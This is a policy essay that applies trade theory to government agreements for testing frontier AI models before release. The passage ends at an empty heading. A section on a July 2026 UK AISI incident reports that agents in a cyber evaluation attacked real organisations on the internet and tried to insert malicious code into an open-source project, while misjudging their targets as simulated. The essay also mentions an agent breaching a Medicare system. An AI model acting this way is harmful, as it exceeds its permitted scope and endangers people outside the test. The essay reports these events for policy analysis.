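Kemp and Wan's theorem extends this remedy to every good at once and to a customs union of any size. With the right common tariff on each good, outsiders trade the same quantities at the same prices as before. The members gain from freer trade with one another, and those who benefit can pay those who lose enough that nobody in the union is worse off. Kemp and Wan concluded that countries could keep enlarging such unions until the whole world traded freely, without harming anyone at any step. This is among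 the strongest theoretical cases for bilateral deals as building blocks.

The theorem shows only that suitable tariffs exist, and it assumes that outsiders keep their tariffs unchanged. Richardson (1995), in *On the Interpretation of the Kemp/Wan Theorem*, constructed a case in which outsiders set tariffs to their own advantage and the union could not make its members better off. Winters, in *Regionalism and the Rest of the World*, objected that commentators who apply the theorem to real trade blocs look at outsiders' share of the members' markets, when outsiders' welfare depends more on how much they can import.

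An equivalent testing agreement would leave unchanged what other testers already receive. Suppose a developer gives UK AISI ten days with a model whose safeguards are off, and two engineers to help. A new agreement with another government meets this condition if UK AISI still gets its ten days, the same version of the model and the two engineers. The developer would have to run the two sets of tests side by side, start earlier or launch later. The new government could pay for the extra engineers, much as the winners in a customs union compensate the losers. Winters's objection also applies. UK AISI's share of government testing might fall from 100% to 50%, but this wouldn't matter if it could still do everything it did before.

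The agreement would also have to leave existing sharing of findings in place. If UK AISI had been passing its results to Japan, and a confidentiality rule in the new agreement stopped this, Japan would be worse off even though no testing time had been lost.

A developer could arrange most of this by reserving some days and staff. But "no worse off" is a low standard for governments that start with nothing. If Kenya had no access and no findings both before and after the agreement, the agreement would still meet that standard.

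Kemp and Wan's unions help such countries by admitting them, which existing members have reason to do because each newcomer brings more trade. A developer has less reason to keep adding testers. If each tester independently has a 50% chance of finding a flaw, a second tester raises the chance that at least one finds it by 25 percentage points, a third by 12.5 and a fourth by about 6. Each tester also takes up engineers' time and creates another place from which the model could leak. Developers would probably stop admitting governments long before every country had a tester inside. Most countries can therefore expect to benefit only if the governments that test share what they find.

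## Equal treatment of governments: the most-favoured-nation rule

If most countries will never have their own testers inside a developer's programme, it matters a great deal whether they can get the same terms as the countries that do. Trade law spreads favourable terms through the most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause, a promise to treat a partner at least as well as any other country. Negotiators used such clauses before the GATT, in European treaties from 1860 and in American policy from 1934, and later wrote them into investment treaties. The GATT made the promise a general rule for all its members.

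### How one tariff cut reaches every member

If a GATT member gives "any advantage, favour, privilege or immunity" to a product from any other country, Article I requires it to give the same treatment "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product from every other member. The rule applies to tariffs, other border charges and formalities, and internal taxes and regulations, according to the introduction to the WTO's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*.

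Suppose Canada charges a 20 per cent tariff on bicycles, so an importer pays $100 on a bicycle worth $500. Japan wants to sell more bicycles and offers to lower its tariff on Canadian wheat if Canada lowers its tariff on bicycles. Canada agrees to 10 per cent, and the importer now pays $50. Canada must now charge 10 per cent on Brazilian and German bicycles too. Brazil doesn't have to ask for the lower rate or offer Canada anything in return. Japan's cut on wheat likewise benefits Australian farmers.

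Canada also enters the new rate in its schedule, a list of the maximum tariffs it has promised to all members. It can later charge less than 10 per cent, but to charge more it must negotiate compensation. If the talks fail, the countries most affected can withdraw concessions of equal value. The GATT had 23 original members, so a bargain between two of them could lower one member's tariff for the other 22 and keep it down. Bilateral deals are most useful as building blocks when a rule like this supports them.

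### The exception for free trade areas

A free trade area breaks Article I. If Canada admits Mexican bicycles duty-free but charges a 10 per cent tariff on Japanese ones, it treats a like product from another member worse. Article XXIV allows this on certain conditions. The countries in the area must remove tariffs and other restrictions on "substantially all" the trade among themselves, and they must not raise barriers against outsiders. If they phase the deal in, they need a plan and a timetable, which should exceed ten years only in exceptional cases. They must also notify the other members, who can examine the terms.

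The first condition stops governments from granting favours one product at a time. Canada can't give Mexico a special rate on bicycles alone. It has to open nearly all its trade with Mexico or offer the bicycle rate to everyone. According to Japan's economy ministry, METI, the second condition exists because regional agreements free trade inside the region but might raise barriers against countries outside it.

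Article XXIV requires much less than Kemp and Wan's theorem does. In the earlier machine example, the deal that ended all of country C's sales would have met the second condition, because the home government left its tariff on C unchanged. A rule against making outsiders' terms worse therefore doesn't stop diversion.

### Automatic and conditional treatment

Article I is unconditional MFN, in which better terms given to one country extend automatically to the others. Under conditional MFN, another country gets those terms only if it offers a concession equivalent to the first partner's. Brazil would have to give Canada something worth as much as Japan's cut on wheat before Canada charged Brazilian bicycles the 10 per cent tariff.

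The main objection to the unconditional version is that it rewards free riders, countries that benefit from a deal without giving anything in return. Suppose Canada's government counts a political loss of 4 for each partner whose bicycles get a lower tariff, because Canadian bicycle makers complain, and a gain of 6 for each partner that opens its market to Canadian exporters. (Canadian cyclists gain from cheaper imports from either partner, but governments often give more weight to producers.) A deal with Japan alone is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If Brazil gets the same tariff without opening its market, the deal is worth 6 − 8 = −2, and Canada turns it down. If Brazil opens its market too, the total is 12 − 8 = 4. But Brazil would prefer that only Japan open its market, and if it holds out for that, Canada may not lower its tariff at all.

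The GATT's history shows that free riding is a real problem. According to the WTO, developing countries largely stayed out of the rounds of tariff cutting, and many made no binding tariff commitments, although they were entitled to the cuts that others made. Richer members still kept cutting tariffs for decades. They also protected themselves through the protocol that brought the 1994 cuts into force, which let a member withhold its cut on a product if the main supplier had taken part in the talks but had not yet put its own commitments into effect. Members apparently tolerated free riding by small suppliers as long as the large ones carried out their commitments.

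Conditional MFN deals with free riders but requires many more negotiations. Once Canada had settled with Japan, each of the 21 other GATT members could ask what Canada wanted in return for the same rate. If all 23 members made one such cut, there could be 483 further negotiations, each about whether, say, a cut on coffee is worth as much as a cut on wheat. The first partner's gain is also less secure. Japan might make a concession to get a 10 per cent rate and find a year later that Brazil had got 5 per cent. Japan would then have to make another concession to get the lower rate, which the unconditional rule would have given it automatically.

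### What the published agreements promise

None of the published terms of testing agreements includes an MFN clause. Britain has published three memoranda with developers online, and none mentions what other governments receive. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) continues an existing research collaboration with UK AISI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says only that cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.

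The British agreement with Google DeepMind suggests unequal treatment. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the company promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models for 36 months. The memorandum doesn't define "priority", which may mean little more than prompt access. But if it means access before other governments, the company can't make the same promise to another government and keep both. Google DeepMind signed an agreement with CAISI five months later.

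Australia's memorandum with Anthropic rules out "preferential treatment" for the company in public purchasing, grants and regulatory decisions (Australian Government, 2026). The phrase doesn't refer to access to models. The memorandum offers technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute and doesn't mention testing before release.

An unpublished MFN clause may still exist, since NIST has only summarised the American agreements. The three British memoranda also cover matters as varied as school tools and data centres, so detailed testing terms may be in other documents. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced another memorandum, on safety research, the same day the DeepMind memorandum came out. The three British memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, so an MFN clause in any of them would not have been binding either.

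### Three promises a clause could make

Unlike a tariff, access to a model has several parts, and an equal-treatment clause could cover any of these:

- Equal timing. When a developer gives one government's testers a model before release, it offers the model to every other government in the scheme on the same day.
- Equal depth. Every government's testers can have the same version of the model, with the same safeguards removed and the same help from engineers.
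- Equal sight of results. Before release, every government in the scheme gets a summary of the dangerous abilities that any tester has found, how serious they are and whether the developer has fixed the problem.

The developer would have to make the first two promises because it controls the model. It could not make the third on its own, since government testers write many of the findings and may classify them.

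Suppose three governments have 100 testers, 10 testers and none. A developer allows 20 days for testing before release, and a full set of tests takes 1,000 person-days. The government with 100 testers starts on the first day, with the model's safeguards off, and finishes in ten days. The government with 10 gets the model ten days later, with safeguards on, which leaves it 100 person-days, enough for a tenth of the tests.

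| | 100 testers | 10 testers | No testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | All the tests, safeguards off | 10% of the tests, safeguards on | Nothing |
| Equal timing | No change | 20% of the tests, safeguards on | A model it can't test |
| Equal depth | No change | 10% of the tests, safeguards off | A model it can't test |
| Equal sight of results | Its own findings and the small institute's | Its own findings and the large institute's | A summary of both institutes' findings |

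Equal timing and equal depth help the small institute, but only the promise about results helps the third government. Australia's position is closer to the third government's than it might seem. Australia was still setting up its institute in May 2026, when it and the UK announced an agreement to share information on AI capabilities and risks (Australian Government, *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security*, 2026). An institute at that stage can learn more from British findings than from early access to a model.

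Requiring equal depth could also reduce testing. Suppose the developer values the large institute's feedback at 6 and the small one's at 1, and that giving full access carries a burden of 4 per institute in engineers' time and risk. Serving the large institute alone has a net value of 6 − 4, or 2. Serving both has a net value of 7 − 8, or −1, so a developer that had promised equal depth would do better to satisfy the clause by giving full access to neither. This is the same free-rider problem as before, with the developer in Canada's place.

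A promise of equal timing has a similar weakness. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to make UK AISI wait, developers who had made such a promise could have honoured both it and the request only by making the American agencies wait too. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the administration had dropped the request. Developers may now give Britain early access, but the reversal does not require them to give it on the same day as they give it to the United States.

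Free riding on results is less of a worry, because sharing a summary takes the large institute almost no effort. The risk is that the small institute's government might stop paying for its ten testers once it could read someone else's findings. No one would then catch the flaws that only a second, independent tester would have found. A clause could address this by requiring governments that already test to share their own findings in return, while exempting those that don't.

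### Time, secrecy and theft

Developers can fairly object that they have few days and few engineers to spare before a launch. Joint testing eases the problem, and NIST (2025) reported that CAISI had worked with UK AISI on evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic systems. However, two experienced institutes can probably share a set-up more easily than ten. Article XX of the GATT lets governments control the distribution of goods in short supply if they respect every member's right to "an equitable share". A testing clause could likewise promise a fair share of the available days, though not necessarily an equal one, because an institute with ten testers may need less of the engineers' time than one with a hundred.

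Some problems won't show up before release, however well testers divide the testing time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic saw the most worrying behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, only once staff were using it internally under monitoring. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but it acknowledged that long-running tasks were hard to probe in a short time. The institute concluded that testing before release is necessary but can't be the main means of control. The promise about results should therefore continue after release.

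Secrecy is harder to overcome. Under Article XXI of the GATT, no member has to supply information if "it considers" disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so each member judges for itself. This exception affects a small part of trade, but much of AI testing concerns weapons and cyberattacks, so a government could use the same wording to withhold almost everything. Article XXI also lacks Article XX's safeguard against unjustifiable discrimination between countries in the same position. A better exception for testing would let governments withhold the details of a finding but not the summary, though governments that want to keep an intelligence advantage would probably resist sharing even the summary.

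Each additional tester makes theft of a model more likely. If every institute had a 1 per cent chance a year of letting a model leak, and the risks were independent, ten institutes would have a 9.6 per cent chance a year of at least one leak. The danger is smaller when the parameters stay on the developer's computers and testers only send questions, but an intruder who took over a tester's account could still use a model with its safeguards off. Giving every government access at the same time, or to the same depth, increases this risk. Sharing summaries of results avoids it, although summaries can also be sensitive.

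### The July 2026 incident at UK AISI

Testing can also hurt people outside the test. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems during a routine cyber evaluation. The institute was comparing two simulated networks and had run seven models on them 122 times. In ten of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which included an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

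A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable model.

The testers had given the agents internet access to download tools, so the agents did not break out of a sealed environment. The testers had also switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Both were common practice. Some task instructions contained mistakes that made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means, though agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were sound. No system monitored the evaluation as it ran. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, had not revisited that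 decision quickly enough.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation to find out why the model had acted this way. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. A tester therefore can't rely on the model to notice when its targets are outside the exercise.

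This incident is worrying for an equal-access clause because it happened at one of the best-staffed government institutes. Ten governments running similar tests would have ten chances to make similar mistakes, and some would have far fewer staff to catch them. But excluding foreign governments would not have prevented four other incidents that Anthropic has described, all in cyber evaluations built by one outside partner. In those, a faulty configuration connected Anthropic's models to the open internet after they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access.

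### Access on condition of security

A clause could make access conditional on security. Any government whose testers met a published standard would get access at the same time and in the same depth as the others, and any whose testers fell below it would lose access until they had fixed the problem. The changes that AISI announced after the incident would be a reasonable first draft of the standard. Testers would have to justify each use of the internet, monitor runs live and be able to block an action, limit in advance what an agent could reach, and check that every task could be solved in the intended way. The standard would also need rules on protecting accounts and on any copies of a model's parameters.

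This condition avoids most of the bargaining that made conditional MFN so burdensome. Canada and Brazil, like every other pair of countries, would have had to agree on what a tariff cut was worth. Governments would negotiate a security standard only once, and each institute would then either meet it or not. A small country could qualify without a large market to offer. It would still need money for secure systems and trained staff, which is a good reason to leave the promise about results outside the condition and ask only that governments keep the summaries confidential.

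The standard could also become a way of keeping rivals out. If the United States or a developer wrote it alone, it might require facilities that only existing insiders have. Article XX similarly guards against "a disguised restriction on international trade". One protection is to hold the insiders to the standard too. In July 2026 UK AISI would have failed a rule requiring live monitoring. If the rule had applied equally to insiders, UK AISI would have lost access for those tests, much as it chose to pause its riskiest ones. Someone other than the competing governments would have to check compliance. UK AISI has said it intends to have METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, review the July incident independently, and a similar reviewer could inspect any institute that applied for access.

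## Why one agreement leads other governments to seek their own

A government with no testers inside a developer's programme can wait for others to share their findings, or it can ask for its own agreement. Many countries left out of trade deals have sought their own. Richard Baldwin explained why in 1993 with his domino theory of regionalism, which holds that each new deal gives excluded countries a stronger reason to seek one.

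### How the dominoes fall

If Canada abolishes its tariffs on Mexican goods but not on Chilean ones, Chilean exporters lose sales to Mexican rivals and press their government to get the same terms. The government may have rejected such a deal a year earlier because producers at home opposed it. Once Chile joins, Peru's exporters face two favoured rivals instead of one, so they press their own government even harder. The process stops when opposition to joining outweighs the exporters' losses in every country still outside.

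The theory assumes that firms lobby harder against losses than for gains, and Baldwin and Jaimovich (2010) give a reason in *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?*. If a trade deal raises profits above normal, new firms enter the market and compete the extra profit away, so the existing firms would have paid for lobbying and gained nothing. A loss attracts no new firms, so firms that win back their old profits keep them. In their three-country model, the outsider that joins still earns less at first than it did before the other two signed anything, and it cannot return to that earlier situation. A long queue of applicants therefore does not prove that a set of deals has made the applicants better off.

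The same logic may apply to testing agreements. Suppose one government has signed an agreement, and each government that hasn't signed suffers a loss equal to the number that have. For five other governments, the burden of signing, which includes staff, secure computers and political opposition, is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively. Each signs if its loss is at least as large as its burden.

| Insiders | Loss from staying outside | Government that joins next |
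|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The one with a cost of 1 |
| 2 | 2 | The one with a cost of 2 |
| 3 | 3 | The one with a cost of 3 |
| 4 | 4 | The one with a cost of 4 |
| 5 | 5 | The one with a cost of 5 |

All five join, but none would have if the first government hadn't signed. Suppose instead that the developer admits no more than four governments, including the first. Those with costs of 1, 2 and 3 get in. The one with a cost of 4 wants to join but can't. The one with a cost of 5 never applies, because its loss stays at 4. Counting only the applicants the developer turned away would therefore understate how many more governments would have joined without the limit.

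Even without a cap, a small increase in one government's cost can stop the chain. If the second government's cost were 2.5 instead of 2, no government would join after the first newcomer, leaving two insiders.

### The evidence from trade

Egger and Larch (2008), in *Interdependent preferential trade agreement memberships*, studied 145 countries between 1955 and 2005 and found that two countries were more likely to enter a trade deal if other countries already had deals. The effect weakened with distance. This fits the theory, since a country usually loses most when its close trading partners favour another country.

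An earlier version of the paper, Egger and Larch's *Interdependent Preferential Trade Agreement Memberships* (2007), separated joining an existing deal from founding a new one. It followed 10,430 pairs of countries in five-year steps, allowing for their size, income and distance apart. The estimates imply that if the share of nearby pairs entering deals rose by 10 percentage points, a pair's chance of joining an existing deal in the next five years rose by about 0.26 percentage points. This effect is fairly large because only about 14 per cent of pairs entered any deal over the 55 years, or a little over 1 per cent in a typical five-year step. The chance of founding a new deal rose by 0.002 percentage points, though this partly reflects how rarely countries founded one.

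However, neighbours often sign at the same time without reacting to each other. The collapse of the Soviet Union, for example, might have sent a dozen countries looking for trade deals at once. Baldwin and Jaimovich (2012), in *Are free trade agreements contagious?*, came closer to testing the mechanism by measuring how much each country's exporters stood to lose. Their index, which the 2010 version sets out in full, multiplies two shares. Suppose 40 per cent of Chile's exports go to Canada, and Canada signs a deal with Mexico, which supplies 20 per cent of Canada's imports. The deal adds 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, to the pressure on Chile to sign with Canada. If Canada took only 5 per cent of Chile's exports, the deal would add 0.01.

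The 2010 version applied this index to 113 countries from 1977 to 2005. A typical rise in the index (one standard deviation) increased a pair of countries' odds of signing an agreement by 43 per cent, or by 52 per cent when only full free trade agreements were counted. Pairs signed in only 0.7 per cent of the years observed, so the 43 per cent increase would raise a typical pair's chance of signing to about 1 per cent a year. Baldwin and Jaimovich also built an index from random trade shares, and it had no detectable effect. A general fashion for trade deals would probably have made the random index appear to have an effect too, so this is good evidence that exporters' losses matter.

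The published version found no support for the rival idea that countries sign bilateral deals because worldwide talks are slow. If AI testing works the same way, the lack of a general agreement wouldn't by itself explain why governments seek bilateral ones.

### What other governments have signed

The first American testing agreements date from August 2024. Five later agreements in the Asia-Pacific region give some idea of what has spread.

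| Date | Parties | What they agreed | Access before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Japan and Anthropic | Technical exchange on ways to evaluate models | No published promise |
| 1 April 2026 | Australia and Anthropic | Technical exchange on abilities and risks | No promise in the text |
| June 2026 | South Korea and Anthropic | Safety evaluations in Korean, and sharing of information on cyber threats | No published promise |
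| 12 June 2026 | Singapore and Microsoft | Joint work on test methods | The parties will explore it |
| 14 October 2026 | Singapore and Anthropic | Technical exchange to evaluate models | No priority access |

None of the five is known to promise access to models before release. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the official notice of the Japanese memorandum, describes an exchange of information and good practice on how companies evaluate their models, which would not require access to an unreleased model.

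Anthropic (2026) announced that it would share its findings with Australia's AI Safety Institute, and GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reported that the company would also take part in joint safety evaluations. The Australian Government's published memorandum mentions only "technical exchanges and collaborations" with safety institutes. More cooperation may follow, because officials described the memorandum as a "head agreement" under which departments could negotiate detailed work on safety. Officials also discussed a separate confidentiality deed with the company in March, so some of the cooperation may rest on terms that aren't public.

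South Korea's agreement has the most specific testing plan. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic and South Korea partner on AI safety and cybersecurity*, the Korea AI Safety Institute will work with Anthropic to evaluate models in Korean. A model may refuse a dangerous request in English but answer the same request in another language, so the agreement could add tests that British and American institutes are less likely to run. It could do so even if the Korean institute received each model only after release.

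Singapore came closest to seeking early access. Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* that the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Microsoft would explore ways to get access to frontier models for testing. The authority acknowledged that Microsoft, unlike Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, is not a leading developer of such models. Microsoft sells other companies' models through its cloud service, but that doesn't entitle it to let a government test them before release.

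Four months later, Singapore signed its own agreement with Anthropic. The agreement also covers incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). But the company's regional head of policy said Singapore does not get priority access to unreleased models (Koh, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*, 2026).

These five agreements come from four countries in one region, and four of them involve the same developer. They can't show how Canada or India has dealt with AI companies, though Anthropic also has an office in India.

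### Dominoes, sales or alarm

If these governments had signed because they were excluded from testing, we would expect them to have at least sought the insiders' access to models before release. Apart from Singapore's agreement with Microsoft, the published terms show little sign that they did. A government that agrees only to technical exchange is still excluded from testing before release. In the worked example, it would have taken on the burden of an agreement and still suffered most of the loss from being excluded.

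Anthropic's expansion explains the dates better. It signed the Japanese memorandum in the week it opened its Tokyo office, its first in the region. It announced the Korean one together with its Seoul office, and the Singaporean one at the opening of its office there. When Anthropic announced the Tokyo office in 2025, months before South Korea signed, it said that Seoul would follow. It also said that its revenue in the region had grown more than tenfold in a year, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Japan "a vital hub for growing our business". The agreements followed an expansion plan that was at least partly commercial, though this does not mean that the company's interest in safety is insincere.

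Governments had commercial aims too. The Australian ministry that negotiated the memorandum released its briefing for ministers under freedom of information law (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026). The first aim listed was to encourage Anthropic to invest and operate in Australia. Officials also expected the memorandum to advertise the country to other leading AI companies, and noted that Anthropic was so far building its own data centres only in the United States. In the released parts of the briefing, they express no worry about falling behind other governments' testers, but much of the file is blacked out. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, publicly described the memorandum as a signal that "we are open for business" (Lab Online, *Australia signs AI collaboration agreement with Anthropic*).

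Competition for investment can also lead governments to join agreements. Egger and Larch describe a version of Baldwin's domino theory in which companies move their factories inside a trade bloc, and countries outside it then join to stop capital from leaving. A factory inside a bloc can sell to all its members without paying tariffs, but Japan's memorandum offers no comparable advantage to a company choosing between Japan and Australia for a data centre, so it's hard to see why it would have put much pressure on Australia.

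Alarm at new models better explains Singapore's agreement with Microsoft. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It gave the model to a limited group of companies instead of releasing it. Lee linked Singapore's move in June to the worldwide concern that followed. Such alarm affects many governments at once, so several might seek agreements in the same month even if none cared what the others had signed. But it can't explain the Japanese memorandum or the Australian one, which officials were already drafting in February.

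Imitation may also have played a part. Anthropic presented the Japanese memorandum as building on its work with CAISI and UK AISI, and Microsoft had similar agreements with both before it signed with Singapore. Each agreement gives the next government a text to copy and a precedent to show its ministers. This makes joining easier without making it any worse to stay outside. If the loss in the worked example stays at 1 but each new agreement cuts every remaining government's cost by 1, the same five governments join in the same order. Even a much longer list of dates therefore couldn't show whether agreements spread through a domino effect or imitation.

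The difference matters because a domino effect requires the first agreement to hurt those outside it, and a testing agreement may well help them. If UK AISI finds a way around a model's safeguards and the developer fixes it, people in Canada are safer too, and their government has less need for its own testers. Similarly, in a trade model by the economist Sang-Seung Yi that Egger and Larch discuss, a new customs union harms the countries outside it but a new free trade area benefits them, so a free trade area need not grow to include every country.

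Early access for cyber defence, which Singapore's authority endorsed, fits Baldwin's theory better. If countries with early access repair their systems first and criminals turn to those that haven't, each country that gains access makes the remaining ones more attractive targets. The effect would be stronger for software that only one country uses, such as its tax system, than for a common web browser, where one repair protects users everywhere. Governments may therefore compete harder for early defensive access than for the right to test.

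### Applicants that need two approvals

A government without a testing agreement can get one only if a developer is willing. According to Baldwin and Jaimovich, Yi showed in 1996 that worldwide free trade is a stable outcome if any country may join a trade bloc, but not necessarily if existing members can veto newcomers. Developers have less reason than trade blocs to admit newcomers, because each extra tester is likely to find fewer new flaws.

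The developer gains from a government's goodwill, especially in a country where it is opening an office. Signing a memorandum on technical exchange earns much of that goodwill and requires few engineers. This may be why such memoranda have spread through the region while government access to models before release has not.

Even a government with a testing agreement can't count on access, as UK AISI found in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The developer's home government can also refuse, so an applicant in effect needs two approvals. If each approves 70 per cent of requests, independently of the other, only 49 per cent succeed.

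The risk of refusal can keep one agreement from leading to others. Suppose a government must hire testers and build secure facilities before anyone will consider its request, and about half of all requests succeed. In the worked example, one insider imposes a loss of 1 on each outsider, so applying is worth only about 0.5 on average. That is less than the lowest joining cost, so nobody applies. With two insiders, the government with a cost of 1 might just find it worthwhile to apply. If it succeeded, the loss would rise to 3 and an application would be worth about 1.5, too little for the government with a cost of 2. An observer would see no rejected applications and might wrongly conclude that other governments weren't interested.

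A government that can't get an agreement might form a group with others in the same position, as countries sometimes do in trade. It could also require testing by law, which removes the need for the developer's consent as long as the company wants to do business in the country. Australia is moving in this direction. In November 2026, seven months after signing its memorandum with Anthropic, it announced plans for a new AI regulator and for rules that would require third-party evaluation of models, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The cause was an OpenAI agent's breach of a government Medicare system in June, not a refusal of access.

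## How the developer's home government controls other governments' access

A foreign institute that wants to test an American model must persuade the developer to allow it, but the US government can overrule any agreement they reach. Trade economists call a similar imbalance a hub-and-spoke pattern, in which one central country (the hub) has a trade deal with each of several others (the spokes), which have no deals among themselves.

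### Why the hub gains

The Canadian economist Ronald Wonnacott analysed this pattern in 1990, when the United States already had a free trade agreement with Canada and was preparing to negotiate one with Mexico. If Canada and Mexico made no deal with each other, only American firms could sell in all three countries without paying tariffs. If each country bought 100 machines a year, a factory in the United States would have a tariff-free market of 300 machines, and one in Canada a market of 200. The American factory could also import parts from both neighbours duty-free, while the Canadian one would pay a tariff on Mexican parts. Both advantages would encourage companies to build in the United States. Diego Puga and Anthony Venables later modelled this choice across whole industries and found that hub-and-spoke deals draw firms to the hub and can widen the gap between spokes.

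The hub also has more bargaining power because it negotiates with each spoke separately. Suppose duty-free access to the American market is worth 10 to Canada if Mexico doesn't have it, and 6 if Mexico does, because Canadian exporters then face more competition. If only Mexico has access, Canada loses 2. The same numbers apply to Mexico. The United States asks each country for concessions that would cost that country 7. The table shows Canada's net gain or loss in each case.

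| | Mexico signs | Mexico refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Canada signs | 6 − 7 = −1 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Canada refuses | −2 | 0 |

Canada does better by signing whatever Mexico does, and the same is true of Mexico. Both therefore sign and end up at −1, although they would have stayed at 0 by refusing together. (If the United States asked for 5 instead of 7, both would finish 1 ahead. Spokes can gain from these deals, but they have little say in how much.)

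A spoke's position can also change without its consent. If Canada signs first, it is at 3. When Mexico signs a year later, Canada falls to −1, even though its own treaty has not changed. In reality, Canada avoided becoming a spoke by joining the American talks with Mexico, and a single agreement among all three countries took effect in 1994.

In AI testing, the US government's strength comes from its power over the developers. UK AISI can send Japan its findings, but it has no frontier model of its own to offer, so other governments can't replace the access that the US withholds. They also have no treaty like the one Canada had. Britain's memoranda are with companies, and the US government is not a party to them, so it breaks no promise when it interferes.

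### The June directive

Britain began 2026 better placed to test American models than any other foreign government. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute released its findings six days later. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

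The evidence for what happened next varies in quality.

| 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Anthropic's statement and the commerce secretary's later letter |
| Late June | Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI confirmed a government request, and an unnamed source identified the offices |
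| July | The government took over approval of partners for early access | Two unnamed sources, whom a White House official contradicted |
| 1 September | Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI | A newspaper report, and an acknowledgement by UK AISI's director |
| Reported 24 September | The Office of the National Cyber Director asked developers to let US agencies test first | Unnamed American and British officials |
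| Reported 11 October | The administration dropped the request | A newspaper report, with no immediate response from the administration or the companies |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for public use. UK AISI helped test those safeguards in the weeks before the launch on 9 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone. As Anthropic described it, the order made no exception for allied governments, including the UK's.

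Anthropic and the administration gave different reasons for the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that they could do the same tasks. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem. Export specialists doubted that the department had the legal power to act, since customers use the models remotely and nothing physically leaves the country.

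Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House to restore British access. A source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU and other allies had also lost access, but Britain sought a deal for itself, much as the theory predicts a spoke will. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) also reports talk at that month's G7 summit of a scheme to give "trusted partners" access.

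Britain never got its exemption, because the Commerce Department lifted the controls for everyone. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, all of them American, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later the department removed the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos 5. UK AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own cyber tests by late July.

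As a condition of Lutnick's decision, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The department could reimpose the controls if the company did not meet these commitments.

The US government had better terms after the dispute than before it. Anthropic promised US agencies expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, technical staff to help the evaluators, and computing power for their research. The company said it hoped this could become a template for global coordination, but its list of commitments included nothing comparable for other governments.

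Officials got OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 without a legal order. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy made the request, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. The source said the government intervened because the model's abilities were close to those of Mythos, and that OpenAI had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. If so, fear of the same treatment, which the Center for American Progress suggested as OpenAI's motive, can't be the whole reason the company cooperated. Altman nevertheless told staff in a memo that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

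### Who approves the partners

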